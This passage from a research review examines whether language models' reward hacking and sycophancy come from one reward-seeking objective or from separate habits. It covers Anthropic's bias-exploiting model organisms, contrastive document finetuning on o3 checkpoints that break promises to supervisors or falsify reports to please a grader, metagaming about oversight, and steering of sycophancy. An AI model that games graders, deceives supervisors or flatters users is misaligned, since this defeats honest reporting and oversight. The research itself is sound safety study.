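Yet suppressing the reward-model-bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak influence can decide the outcome when two answers are close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that habit adds 5 points to chocolate's score, the reward-model-bias features add 1, and vegetables score 5.5. Chocolate wins 6 to 5.5, but without the features it loses 5 to 5.5. So Anthropic can be right that these features cause the model to choose chocolate for an omelette, even if habit contributes most of chocolate's score.

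The combined rule discussed earlier allows for this mixture of a large habit weight for chocolate and a smaller contribution from belief about reward. Such mixtures seem to be normal in language models. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one path depends on recognizing Jordan and another promotes naming any sport.

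The organism practised both the chocolate and voting biases in training, but only chocolate clearly had a strong mechanism of its own. This may be because the voting bias applies to political discussions, and a question about law schools is at best borderline political. The question may have triggered the voting habit only weakly, so that the general mechanism produced most of the behaviour. If so, even a single bias could look like a habit in its usual setting and like part of an objective elsewhere.

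### Feature 30277 in the Llama organism

Sheshadri and colleagues looked for a similar feature in the Llama organism. They used an existing SAE from the company Goodfire that had not been trained on the documents about reward models. For each feature, they summed its activation on the marker that opens the assistant's reply across all the DPO prompts, then inspected the 20 features with the highest totals.

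Feature 30277 is active where the model organism exploits a range of biases, including giving a country's population in brackets, writing needless decimal places, recommending films, urging people to vote and setting out contrasts as lists. It is also active in the training documents, on mentions of the Oxford study and descriptions of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the model has learned "a common mechanism underlying these diverse behaviors".

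That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because they report no test of what happens when the feature's strength changes. In the original Llama, feature 30277 is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and on some text about machine learning. Population figures and needless decimals look rather technical, so the feature might respond to them in any model. That explanation is less plausible for film recommendations and reminders to vote. Researchers could check by giving the organism's biased answers to the original Llama and measuring the feature there. If it is just as active, its activity reflects the text and is not evidence of what the organism learned.

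Using an SAE from before the training causes another problem, because the SAE can represent the organism's activations only with the features it already has. If training on the documents added a new direction to the activations, that direction would show up as activity in old features that point in a similar direction. A feature for technical text might then become active because of something quite different that has no feature of its own.

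A causal test seems feasible, since Goodfire, which made the SAE, demonstrates steering with its features in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The first step would be to turn feature 30277 down and see whether the organism exploits several unrelated biases less, particularly the held-out ones. Without that test, the Llama evidence suggests a shared representation but not a shared cause. It is considerably weaker than the evidence from Haiku.

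### Traces of the training subject

Even a shared internal cause wouldn't show that the model has an objective. The same documents describe all the biases, so the model might have a single representation of "the things those documents described". That representation could help cause every biased answer without representing anything the model is trying to achieve.

Training on a narrow subject leaves this kind of trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built from seven models. They ran each organism and the model it was built from on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the organism's training, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words).

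This average difference revealed the training subject quite clearly. When the researchers added it to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. A language-model investigator with access to such traces and a limit of five questions identified the broad subject of training in 91 per cent of cases. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it in 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

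Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. They tested this by removing the trace. If u is a direction of length one along the average difference, the altered activation is

h′ = h_trained + [u · (h_original − h_trained)] u

This gives the trained model the original model's value along u and changes nothing else. It worsened predictions of the training documents in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions of unrelated text, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. The third was harder to interpret because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage.

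Turning up a feature can change what a model writes about without showing that the model has a corresponding goal. In the barista joke example, turning up the trace made the model write about finance, but that doesn't show that the model had a goal of discussing stocks. Likewise, turning up a trace of documents about reward-model biases might produce chocolate and film recommendations simply because the documents mention them.

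This could explain a good deal of the Llama result. In an example with invented numbers, feature 30277 becomes active when its input exceeds 4. Technical text supplies 5, a sentence with a population figure supplies 2, and other conversation supplies 0. If training on the documents adds 3 everywhere, the sentence with the population figure reaches 5 and activates the feature, while other conversation reaches only 3 and does not. The feature would then seem to respond specifically to biased answers, although training left the same trace in all text. This explanation again works better for population figures than for films.

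The same account fits the Haiku organism less well. Minder and colleagues' traces appear on ordinary web text, while the main Haiku feature was active in only one of 100 prompts without the chat layout. The tools could explain part of this difference, because Lindsey and colleagues trained their transcoder on the organism itself, and it may have learned a shift present in all text as part of the background. But a simple trace of the documents wouldn't explain why the feature became active when the same words appeared in a chat.

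However, the organism's practice chats could also have taught it to represent the biases as a group. The chats covered many topics, but all involved exploiting biases, so representing "those biases from the documents" in every chat would have helped the model predict the answers it was training on. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suggest that tying the biases to the assistant character was probably the simplest mechanism available. They also describe the model as "thinking" about the biases all the time, but a feature that is always active could equally reflect a standing association between being an assistant and a list of behaviours.

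Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and a weaker one after more realistic training on a single field. The type of training also mattered in *AuditBench* (2026), for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 Llama models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator look for them. On document-trained models with the milder of two kinds of concealment training, tools that read or alter activations raised the investigator's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on example conversations, these tools made almost no difference. SAEs helped little on either type, so they won't necessarily help an investigator even when training leaves a readable trace.

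Mixing unrelated text into the training documents can weaken the traces. When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 samples of web text to 40,000 documents, they could read substantially less from the activations. With 80,000 samples, steering with the activation difference had almost no special effect. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially the small Llama. If someone retrained an RM-sycophant this way and a shared feature still controlled its biases, overfitting to the documents would be a less likely explanation for the feature.

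### Separating a goal from a topic

To find out what the shared features represent, researchers need to change them in a setting where what raises the score differs from what the documents described. With the existing Haiku organism, they could suppress the reward-model-bias features during the news-article test, which measures a preference the documents never mentioned. If the organism's 11-point tendency to favour reward models disappeared, the features would represent more than a fixed list of biases. But suppression might also remove the tendency by making the model worse at understanding an article about reward models.

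A cleaner test would require training a new model organism on documents that include decoy behaviours. The documents might report that AI systems often end their answers with a proverb, but that the Oxford study found proverbs had no effect on reward-model scores. The organism would practise exploiting some biases, but would not practise the decoys or a set of held-out biases. The documents would need to discuss the decoys and the held-out biases equally often, and attribute them to AI systems equally often. Researchers could then find the features active across the practised biases and turn them up or down.

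| Change to the shared features | If they represent what raises the score | If they represent what the documents described |
|---|---|---|
| Turn them up | Held-out biases become more common, but decoys don't | Both become more common |
| Turn them down | Held-out biases become less common, but decoys don't | Both become less common |

The predictions in the second column also apply to an organism that imitates the AI systems in its documents, because those systems use proverbs too. Turning the features up would be more useful than turning them down, because an organism that already rarely used proverbs could hardly use them less.

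Researchers could also avoid relying on an SAE's labels by building a direction from pairs of prompts that differ only in the property being tested. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* does this for a Qwen model, using pairs in which an automatic process grades the answers in one prompt and a human grades them in the other. For the new organism, both prompts in a pair could mention reward models and proverbs, with the reward model favouring proverbs in one and ignoring them in the other. Their shared topic would largely cancel out of the difference between their activations. If adding that difference made the organism exploit its held-out biases more but did not change its behaviour on the decoys, a trace of the documents' subject could not easily explain the result.

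## Do models from frontier training runs act on beliefs about their grader?

Researchers trained the Haiku and Llama organisms to exploit the biases of an imaginary reward model, so their behaviour doesn't show whether the ordinary training of commercial models produces anything similar. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, looked for similar behaviour in unreleased versions of o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model.

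The grader in their work is a fictional OpenAI program that scores code in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward in this kind of training comes from a check, such as whether the code passes its tests, rather than from a reward model that imitates human ratings. The team counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what this grader rewards change what it does, whether it pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

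### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

The method is called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. It needs a choice with no right answer, such as how to build a list in Python. A programmer can write a compact one-line expression, called a list comprehension, or a longer for-loop. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The team writes a description of a world in which the grader gives higher scores to code with comprehensions, and another description in which the people who use coding assistants prefer for-loops.
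2. A language model breaks each description into facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers.
3. The team trains one copy of the model under study on both sets of documents, which it matches for length so that neither party gets more attention.
4. It trains another copy on the reverse claims, in which the grader favours for-loops and users favour comprehensions.
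5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the team counts how often each writes comprehensions. The prompts don't mention anyone's preference.

The team did the same with single and double quotation marks, and with code that either handles errors gracefully or stops at once. Besides conflicts between the grader and users, it tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional EU law, which it expected to matter little to a model writing code.

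Planting only the belief about the grader would not be enough. A model that wrote more comprehensions might assume that users like them too (the belief transfer discussed earlier), or might simply have them in mind (salience). When the documents also say that users have the opposite preference, a model that wants to please users has a reason to avoid comprehensions, and both copies have read equally about both styles.

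The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

Some invented rates show how it works:

| Model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Users want comprehensions, grader wants loops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
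| Follows users | 45% | 75% | −30 points |
| Likes comprehensions regardless | 80% | 80% | 0 |

In the rule used earlier in this report, let g be how strongly beliefs about the grader move the model, u how strongly beliefs about users move it, and α the effect of everything else, including habit. The log-odds of writing comprehensions are α + g − u in one copy and α − g + u in the other. Subtracting the second from the first cancels α and leaves a gap of 2(g − u). For the model that follows the grader, the log-odds are about 0.85 and −0.41, so the gap is about 1.25 and g exceeds u by about 0.63.

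Habit cancels out of this calculation, so a large gap isn't evidence that a model lacks habits. The gap also shows only how much the model cares about the grader relative to users, so a model that cared a great deal about both equally would have a gap of zero.

The design is useful for the dispute over the organisms because it rules out both imitation and practice. The documents never show an AI system acting on the grader's preference, and the model has not been trained to follow that preference. The test with a fifty-third bias, suggested earlier for the Llama organism, would work in much the same way, but nobody seems to have run it on either organism.

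### Checking the method on models with known dispositions

Højmark and colleagues first checked whether the gap could identify a disposition they had trained into a model. They made three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to favour a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. For each organism, they gave the model tasks in which the three parties wanted incompatible things and instructed it to side with one of them. They kept the attempts in which it did so, had the model rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing that party as its own goal, and trained it on the rewritten attempts. After training, each organism sided with its party in 67 to 72 per cent of 54 attempts at similar conflicts without the instruction.

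On short Python problems, the gap correctly identified the party that each of the three organisms was trained to favour. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the organism trained to favour the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. The method also worked for the grader and leadership organisms on three more complicated sets of tasks, but there the organism trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader on average.

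The team attributes this result to the organism rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and earlier attempts at a user-pleasing version had often fallen back on a ranking that puts OpenAI's policies above users' requests. Compared with the original model, the user organism had moved towards users on all four sets of tasks. This defence is reasonable, but the sign of a single gap can still mislead. Someone who didn't know the user organism's history would have concluded from three of the four sets that it slightly preferred the grader. Measuring how the gap changes from one version of a model to another gives safer evidence.

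The team then tried the method on models that it had not made. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, on programming tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the files that contained the tests. This table gives the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions on short Python problems:

| Model | Original | Trained to reward-hack |
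|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood's researchers had formed the same impression of the two models during training, when gpt-oss-120b learned faster and reasoned more explicitly about reward.

These results are good evidence against the view that reward hacking is only a set of quirks. A habit of editing test files wouldn't make a model's behavior depend on whether it believes a grader rewards loops, and the planted documents never mentioned the exploits. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have made beliefs about the grader affect behavior more in general. But the results cover only two models, and the effect on Kimi was small. On one of the other sets of tasks, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative and very uncertain. The documents also described OpenAI's grader, so they may have less effect on a model that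 OpenAI didn't train.

The same models also have habits that don't seem to depend on such beliefs. On the promise-keeping task described below, both versions of Kimi almost never wrote code that catches errors, no matter who the documents said preferred it. The models rarely mentioned that preference in their reasoning, so the documents had little chance to change the habit.

In a plain chat, Højmark and colleagues asked the gpt-oss reward hacker which coding style users prefer, a fact it had just learned from documents. In 23 of 96 attempts it gave no usable answer, because it treated the question as something to look up in a repository, on the web or in some other source that wasn't there. The researchers connect this to the model having learned in training to search for information about graders. So the model with by far the larger gap after reward-hacking training also had a habit that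 persisted where it could neither help nor earn reward.

### Following the grader during o3's training

The main experiment used four saved versions (checkpoints) of o3 from a capabilities-focused part of its reinforcement learning. None had undergone safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, then measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks. Ten of these sets involved programming in an awkward situation, such as writing a compliance report for an airline whose sensor readings all exceed the legal limit.

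The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in comparisons with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The team puts the probability that the grader's average gap grew at essentially 1 for all three comparisons, but this accounts only for the uncertainty from a limited number of answers, not for how a second run of reinforcement learning might have differed.

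The grader's lead over users clearly grew on short Python problems. It probably shrank on tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, where the estimated probability of an increase was 0.17.

A loss of influence by users or leadership probably doesn't explain the growing gap. The grader's lead also grew over EU law, which the team chose because it should have had little influence to lose. A more serious possibility is that later checkpoints are more influenced by everything in the documents. The stable gaps among the other three parties are only weak evidence against this. If a model gives users, leadership and EU law about equal weight, the gaps among them are close to zero, and doubling the influence of every planted belief would keep them there while doubling the grader's lead.

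There is some reason to worry that models act on beliefs about their grader. When Højmark and colleagues asked directly, every checkpoint could recall the grader's preference almost perfectly. But during the ten more awkward tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the planted preferences more often. Among the longest fifth of reasoning traces, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1 to 11 per cent.

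The team therefore recalculated the gaps using only answers in which the model's reasoning recalled a planted preference correctly and didn't mix up any others. The grader's lead still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison, so better recall is unlikely to explain all of the growth. But the filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten tasks, and the few early answers that do mention the grader may be unusual in other ways.

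On the four sets of tasks where the team counted mentions of each party, the models' reasoning was almost entirely about the grader. They hardly ever mentioned what users or leadership wanted, or what EU law required. In many answers, the model may therefore have followed the only preference it considered. That still counts as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, but not as a decision to overrule the users. Paying more attention to the grader than to anyone else may also be part of reward-seeking.

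### Breaking a promise

Few people care which kind of loop a model writes, so the team also tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty. In the test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming job. To get the necessary permissions, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then finish the job only by breaking the promise.

One version of the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other version swapped the two. The rates of promise-breaking were:

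| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2, so the difference between the checkpoints doesn't depend on the choice of scale. In a second task, which pressures the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

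The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewards completion, but it had done so about as often before it read any of the documents. The high rate is therefore not the effect of teaching the model that dishonesty pays. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, nearly eliminated the promise-breaking.

This amounts to the reversal test described earlier, in which a model comes to believe that its grader disapproves of something it already does. A fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what should have survived, but the behaviour mostly disappeared. Reading about honesty can't fully explain the drop, because both copies read a lot about it. (It probably had some effect on the early checkpoint, which broke its promise much less often than before under either set of documents.) For this one behaviour, the late checkpoint acts more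 like a model with one objective than one with a set of quirks.

In a transcript the team hand-picked, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it kept its promise, and planned to make the promise and break it. Here the model considered both parties before siding with the grader. But the documents described dilemmas much like the one in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how far the effect would extend to situations the documents don't describe.

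### Reasoning about oversight

Reading a model's reasoning might be a simpler way to find out whether it is trying to please a grader. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) tracks such reasoning over the same part of o3's training. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task as the prompt presents it, such as hidden tests.

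Over training, metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and capabilities. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because it also appeared in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length. In one experiment, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated increased substantially over training in this version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. So the reasoning seems to depend on what is at stake in the task and is more than a verbal habit.

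Metagaming is still a poor measure of reward-seeking. A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, or act on beliefs about the grader that it never writes down. In one task, a survey meant to reveal power-seeking, OpenAI found that the model reasoned increasingly about oversight and reward during this training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

Metagaming also complicates tests that state the grader's preference in the prompt, like those given to the Llama organism. When Højmark and colleagues put their conflicts between parties into prompts, both the early and late checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one didn't consistently lean further. The models also often ignored the stated preferences unless instructed to consider each party's wishes. For GPT-5.5, a later model with safety training, a one-line hint that the task was more than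 it seemed could turn a clear lean towards the grader into a slight lean against it. These results make the Llama organism's weak result on the news articles less surprising, since nothing there prompted it to think about the evaluators.

The team concludes that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank models by it, probably because later models recognize the test. That may well be right, but the argument is a little circular. The prompts and the documents disagreed about whether reward-seeking grew, and the team trusts the documents partly because they produced the expected result. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which could have shrunk its response to anything stated in a prompt. A better reason to prefer the documents is that they passed the check on Redwood's models, which the team had no part in training.

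Alignment training changed metagaming in different ways on different tasks. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the o3 model that it eventually deployed:

| Task | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Programming task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Reason to score badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misaligned actions on the log task fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model became honest for the right reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Training on documents could help answer this. If the deployed model's honesty still depends on what it believes graders reward, documents that plant the opposite belief should make it falsify logs again.

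Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. After manual review, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, though this counts only reasoning that the model put into words.

### Grader awareness inside Claude

A model may also be aware of a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes looking for this awareness in the model's internal activity with simple probes and a tool that turns activations into text. Unspoken awareness of a grader was common in some training environments, especially programming ones where the grader was easy to exploit. It usually looked like a passive expectation of being graded, but in some cases the model seemed to act to satisfy the grader it assumed was there. Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, which had revealed the Haiku organism's shared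 features, but couldn't find this awareness with them.

Anthropic's researchers then tested whether grader awareness affects behaviour. They built directions in the model's activations from pairs of contrasting prompts and used them to suppress the awareness while the model worked. Several behaviours that graders seemed to encourage became less common, and the model earned less reward. But Anthropic describes the changes as mainly superficial. They concerned habits of style and presentation that were not obviously desirable, and the suppression caused no egregious rise in misaligned behaviour.

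The experiment resembles the one in which researchers suppressed the reward-model-bias features of the Haiku organism, except that nobody had planted anything in this model. It suggests that one kind of internal state contributes to several ways of pleasing a grader, as the objective reading predicts. But the contribution seems modest, because if a drive to satisfy graders caused most of the model's behavior, suppressing it should have changed more than style. This isn't conclusive, since the steering may have missed part of the drive.

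Another result fits a mixture of motives. When Anthropic made the training environments look more like deployment, some of the same programming behaviours changed considerably, although grader awareness fell only a little. Something else about the setting must also have affected them, and habits triggered by particular cues are an obvious candidate. The internal signs of grader awareness were weaker in deployment than in training, so habit would explain a larger share of any grader-pleasing style that remained in deployment.

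Højmark and colleagues caution that these findings concern awareness of a grader, which is not the same as seeking its reward. The suppression experiment partly addresses this limitation by linking awareness to behaviour. But the researchers didn't change what the model believed the grader wanted, so it is hard to know whether the model would have dropped its stylistic habits on learning that graders disliked them.

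### From graders to users

The clearest evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one model family, and OpenAI never released those checkpoints. Safety training might have reduced the tendency or merely hidden it. There is a little evidence from released models: the original gpt-oss-120b had a 33-point gap in the grader's favour, compared with 2 points for the original Kimi K2.5. But the absolute size of a gap can depend on how convincing the documents about each party are, so these two numbers are weaker evidence than the growth across o3's checkpoints.

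Most of the tasks were also short programming tasks, where automatic grading is common and cues such as unit tests are easy to notice. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task. A model might think about graders when it writes code but rely on a general sense of what satisfies people when it gives advice on a divorce.

None of these experiments directly measures flattery or agreement with users. The "users" in the documents are a worldwide community of developers with opinions about quotation marks, not a person in the conversation who wants praise for a business plan. A model that optimized only for its grader's score could flatter that person or correct them, depending on which it believed would score better.

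The method could be adapted to test why a model agrees with mistaken users. One copy of the model could read that graders reward correcting these users while the users prefer agreement. A second copy could read that graders reward agreement while the users prefer correction. Both copies would then talk to users who were wrong. If the model flatters to please the grader, the second copy would agree more often. If it flatters to please the user, the first copy would agree more often. If it agrees out of habit, both would agree about equally often.

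## Is sycophancy towards users one disposition or several?

User sycophancy covers several behaviours, which may not share a cause. A chatbot might call a weak business plan brilliant, agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia and take the user's side against a flatmate, all because it tends to please whoever it is talking to. Or each behaviour could be a separate habit that training reinforced. The same question arose about chocolate and variable names, but nobody planted sycophancy on purpose, so researchers have no list of intended flaws to check their answers against.

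### The kinds of sycophancy

| Kind | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual agreement | Accepts a claim that it would otherwise correct | Agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 |
| Opinion agreement | Gives up a neutral position and adopts the user's view | Decides, after the user insists, that cats make better pets |
| Praise | Compliments the user regardless of merit | Calls a routine question brilliant |
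| Emotional validation | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not | Tells someone who wants payment for helping family that it is natural to feel hurt |
| Siding in a conflict | Supports whoever is telling the story | Clears both parties to the same quarrel |

Most research concerns open agreement with checkable errors. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and counted 44 on this behaviour, 12 on open praise and 11 on open validation of emotions. About 94 per cent of the 106 experts they surveyed agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Most considered flattery sycophantic, but opinion was mixed on feedback that a model softens to spare the user.

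Requests for advice rarely have a right answer, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' answers with people's. On about 3,000 requests, the models validated the user's feelings in 72 per cent of answers, and people did so in 22 per cent. The paper also measured two less obvious ways of protecting a user's self-image, indirectness (hedging instead of giving clear guidance) and framing (accepting the assumptions built into a question).

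To test how models respond to conflicts, Cheng and colleagues took stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose stories in which other readers had judged the narrator not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48 per cent of pairs. This figure may somewhat overstate the problem, because a retelling from the wrongdoer's side can make the wrong look smaller, and a person who read only that version might also clear the narrator.

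### What would a single disposition predict?

Suppose that each model m has one general tendency to please users, with strength s_m. In the simplest case, it affects every form of sycophancy k in this way:

log-odds of form k in model m = a_k + λ_k · s_m

Here a_k is how common form k is apart from the tendency, and λ_k is a positive number for how strongly the tendency affects it. The forms can have very different rates even if they share one tendency, so models may validate feelings more often than they tell both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. Separate habits would allow any pattern across models. But if there is a single tendency, a model that praises users more than another does on the same prompts should also agree with them more, and anything that raises s should raise every form.

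How sycophantic a model looks relative to others can depend on the measure. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, a benchmark of how models respond to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. The two benchmarks may have tested different versions of Gemini, but rankings also differ between measures within ELEPHANT. GPT-5 gave the most direct advice of the 11 models but accepted users' unsupported assumptions about as often as the worst of them.

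ELEPHANT's published scores also allow a rough calculation of how the forms vary together across models. On the requests for advice, indirectness correlates at about 0.9 with framing but only about 0.1 with validation. On posts by people whom readers judged to be in the wrong, indirectness and validation correlate at about 0.7. Eleven models are too few to settle much, and leaving out just Qwen raises the correlation of 0.1 to nearly 0.5. A shared tendency could explain part of this pattern but can't easily explain the reversals.

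If a model aimed for a high score rather than the user's approval, the forms of sycophancy need not increase together. If it predicted that graders would reward praise and penalize false agreement, it would compliment users while correcting them, and one aim would explain both. Evidence that the forms don't increase together therefore counts against a general urge to please users much more than it counts against a single aim of scoring well.

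### Steering agreement and praise separately

The best-known argument that sycophancy is several dispositions draws on evidence from models' internals. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested models on short questions with known answers, such as sums and which country a city is in. They varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the answer included praise, which gave them examples of sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a false claim, and of genuine agreement, where it repeats a true one. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user made no claim, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for deference.

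To find how the model represents a behaviour, they averaged its activations over answers with the behaviour and subtracted the average over answers without it:

w = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

The result, a difference-in-means direction, points from one group of activations towards the other. The team compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both of the others in every layer. The model seems to represent agreement in general at first, and to distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one only in later layers.

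Perpendicular directions could still affect the same behaviours, so the team also tried steering. They added a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model wrote, h′ = h + αw, and measured all three behaviours. This table gives average changes over the model's layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction added | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
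| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The effects remained selective after the researchers removed what each direction shared with the other two. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, steering towards sycophantic agreement still changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected one.

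Other researchers had already steered "sycophancy" as a whole with a single direction, but that seems to be poor evidence that it is a single disposition. Vennemeyer and colleagues seem right to argue that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so it can change several separate behaviours at once.

Their own results are also limited, because sycophantic agreement started near zero as a result of the filter on questions, and percentage points make changes near zero look small. Suppose that steering raises sycophantic agreement from 0.5 to 17 per cent, an increase of 3.7 in log-odds. If praise also started at 0.5 per cent and steering raised its log-odds by 1, praise would reach only 1.3 per cent. The table would show a change of less than one point, although the effect on praise was more than a quarter of the effect on agreement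 in log-odds.

The researchers also added the compliments to the answers themselves, so the praise direction captures what the model represents when an answer contains flattering words. That may be quite different from whatever leads it to flatter someone unprompted. Steering with this direction could make the model use more flattering words in the same way that steering towards a topic makes it write more about that topic. The experiment still shows that a developer can change one of these behaviours without changing the other much, so a fix for false agreement may leave flattery unchanged.

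### Facts, opinions and reasons for agreeing

Agreement may also divide into subtypes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the assistant corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers trained probes on a model's activations to distinguish sycophantic replies from others, then tested the probe for one subtype on the other. They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance.

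| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Each probe on its own subtype | 0.93–0.98 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Factual probe on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Probes and steering both suggest that Gemma represents opinion and factual sycophancy in much the same way, while Llama represents them more separately. In Gemma, steering with either direction worked about equally well on both subtypes. In Llama, the opinion direction shifted opinion sycophancy by 59 points, but the factual direction shifted it by only 19. Whether sycophancy is one disposition may therefore depend on how a particular model was built and trained, though two models are too few to show which difference between them matters.

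Baez and colleagues also reduced Llama's sycophancy further by adjusting the two directions separately than by adjusting one combined direction. The lowest rate they reached was 7 per cent instead of 14 for opinions, and 9 per cent instead of 11 for facts. Adjusting two strengths can hardly give a worse result than adjusting one, so the small gain on facts is little evidence that the distinction is useful in practice, but the larger gain on opinions suggests that it is.

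Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tried to separate reasons for agreeing by giving a Gemma 2 model system prompts that made it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The answers were similar, and a classifier given only the text identified the type of prompt 57.8 per cent of the time. A probe on the model's activations identified it every time from layer 14 onward.

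This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts described different personas and a probe could succeed by detecting which persona the prompt contained. Jain and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the test without personas, using situations that put different kinds of pressure on the model. The probe was still right 96.7 per cent of the time, but a flattering user and a threatening argument also differ in content, so it may have been detecting the situation rather than the model's reason for agreeing. The three modes also shared one dominant direction, with their differences confined to weaker ones, and used largely the same attention heads, the components that move information between words.

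Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a similar mixture of shared parts and separate directions. In twelve open models, the attention heads most involved in factual sycophancy had a median overlap of 67 per cent with those most involved in evaluating false statements. In the five models where Pandey examined opinion agreement, it used many of the same heads, but their output pointed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual sycophancy. Finding separate directions therefore doesn't show that separate components produced them.

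However, the heads seem to carry a signal that something is wrong rather than a tendency to please. When Pandey silenced them in a small Gemma model, factual sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed. The signal apparently helps the model resist pressure from the user. It also survived training that made two models much less sycophantic. That is reassuring, since a model has to register an error to correct it, but it doesn't explain why the model sometimes agrees with the user despite the signal.

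### What raises several forms at once

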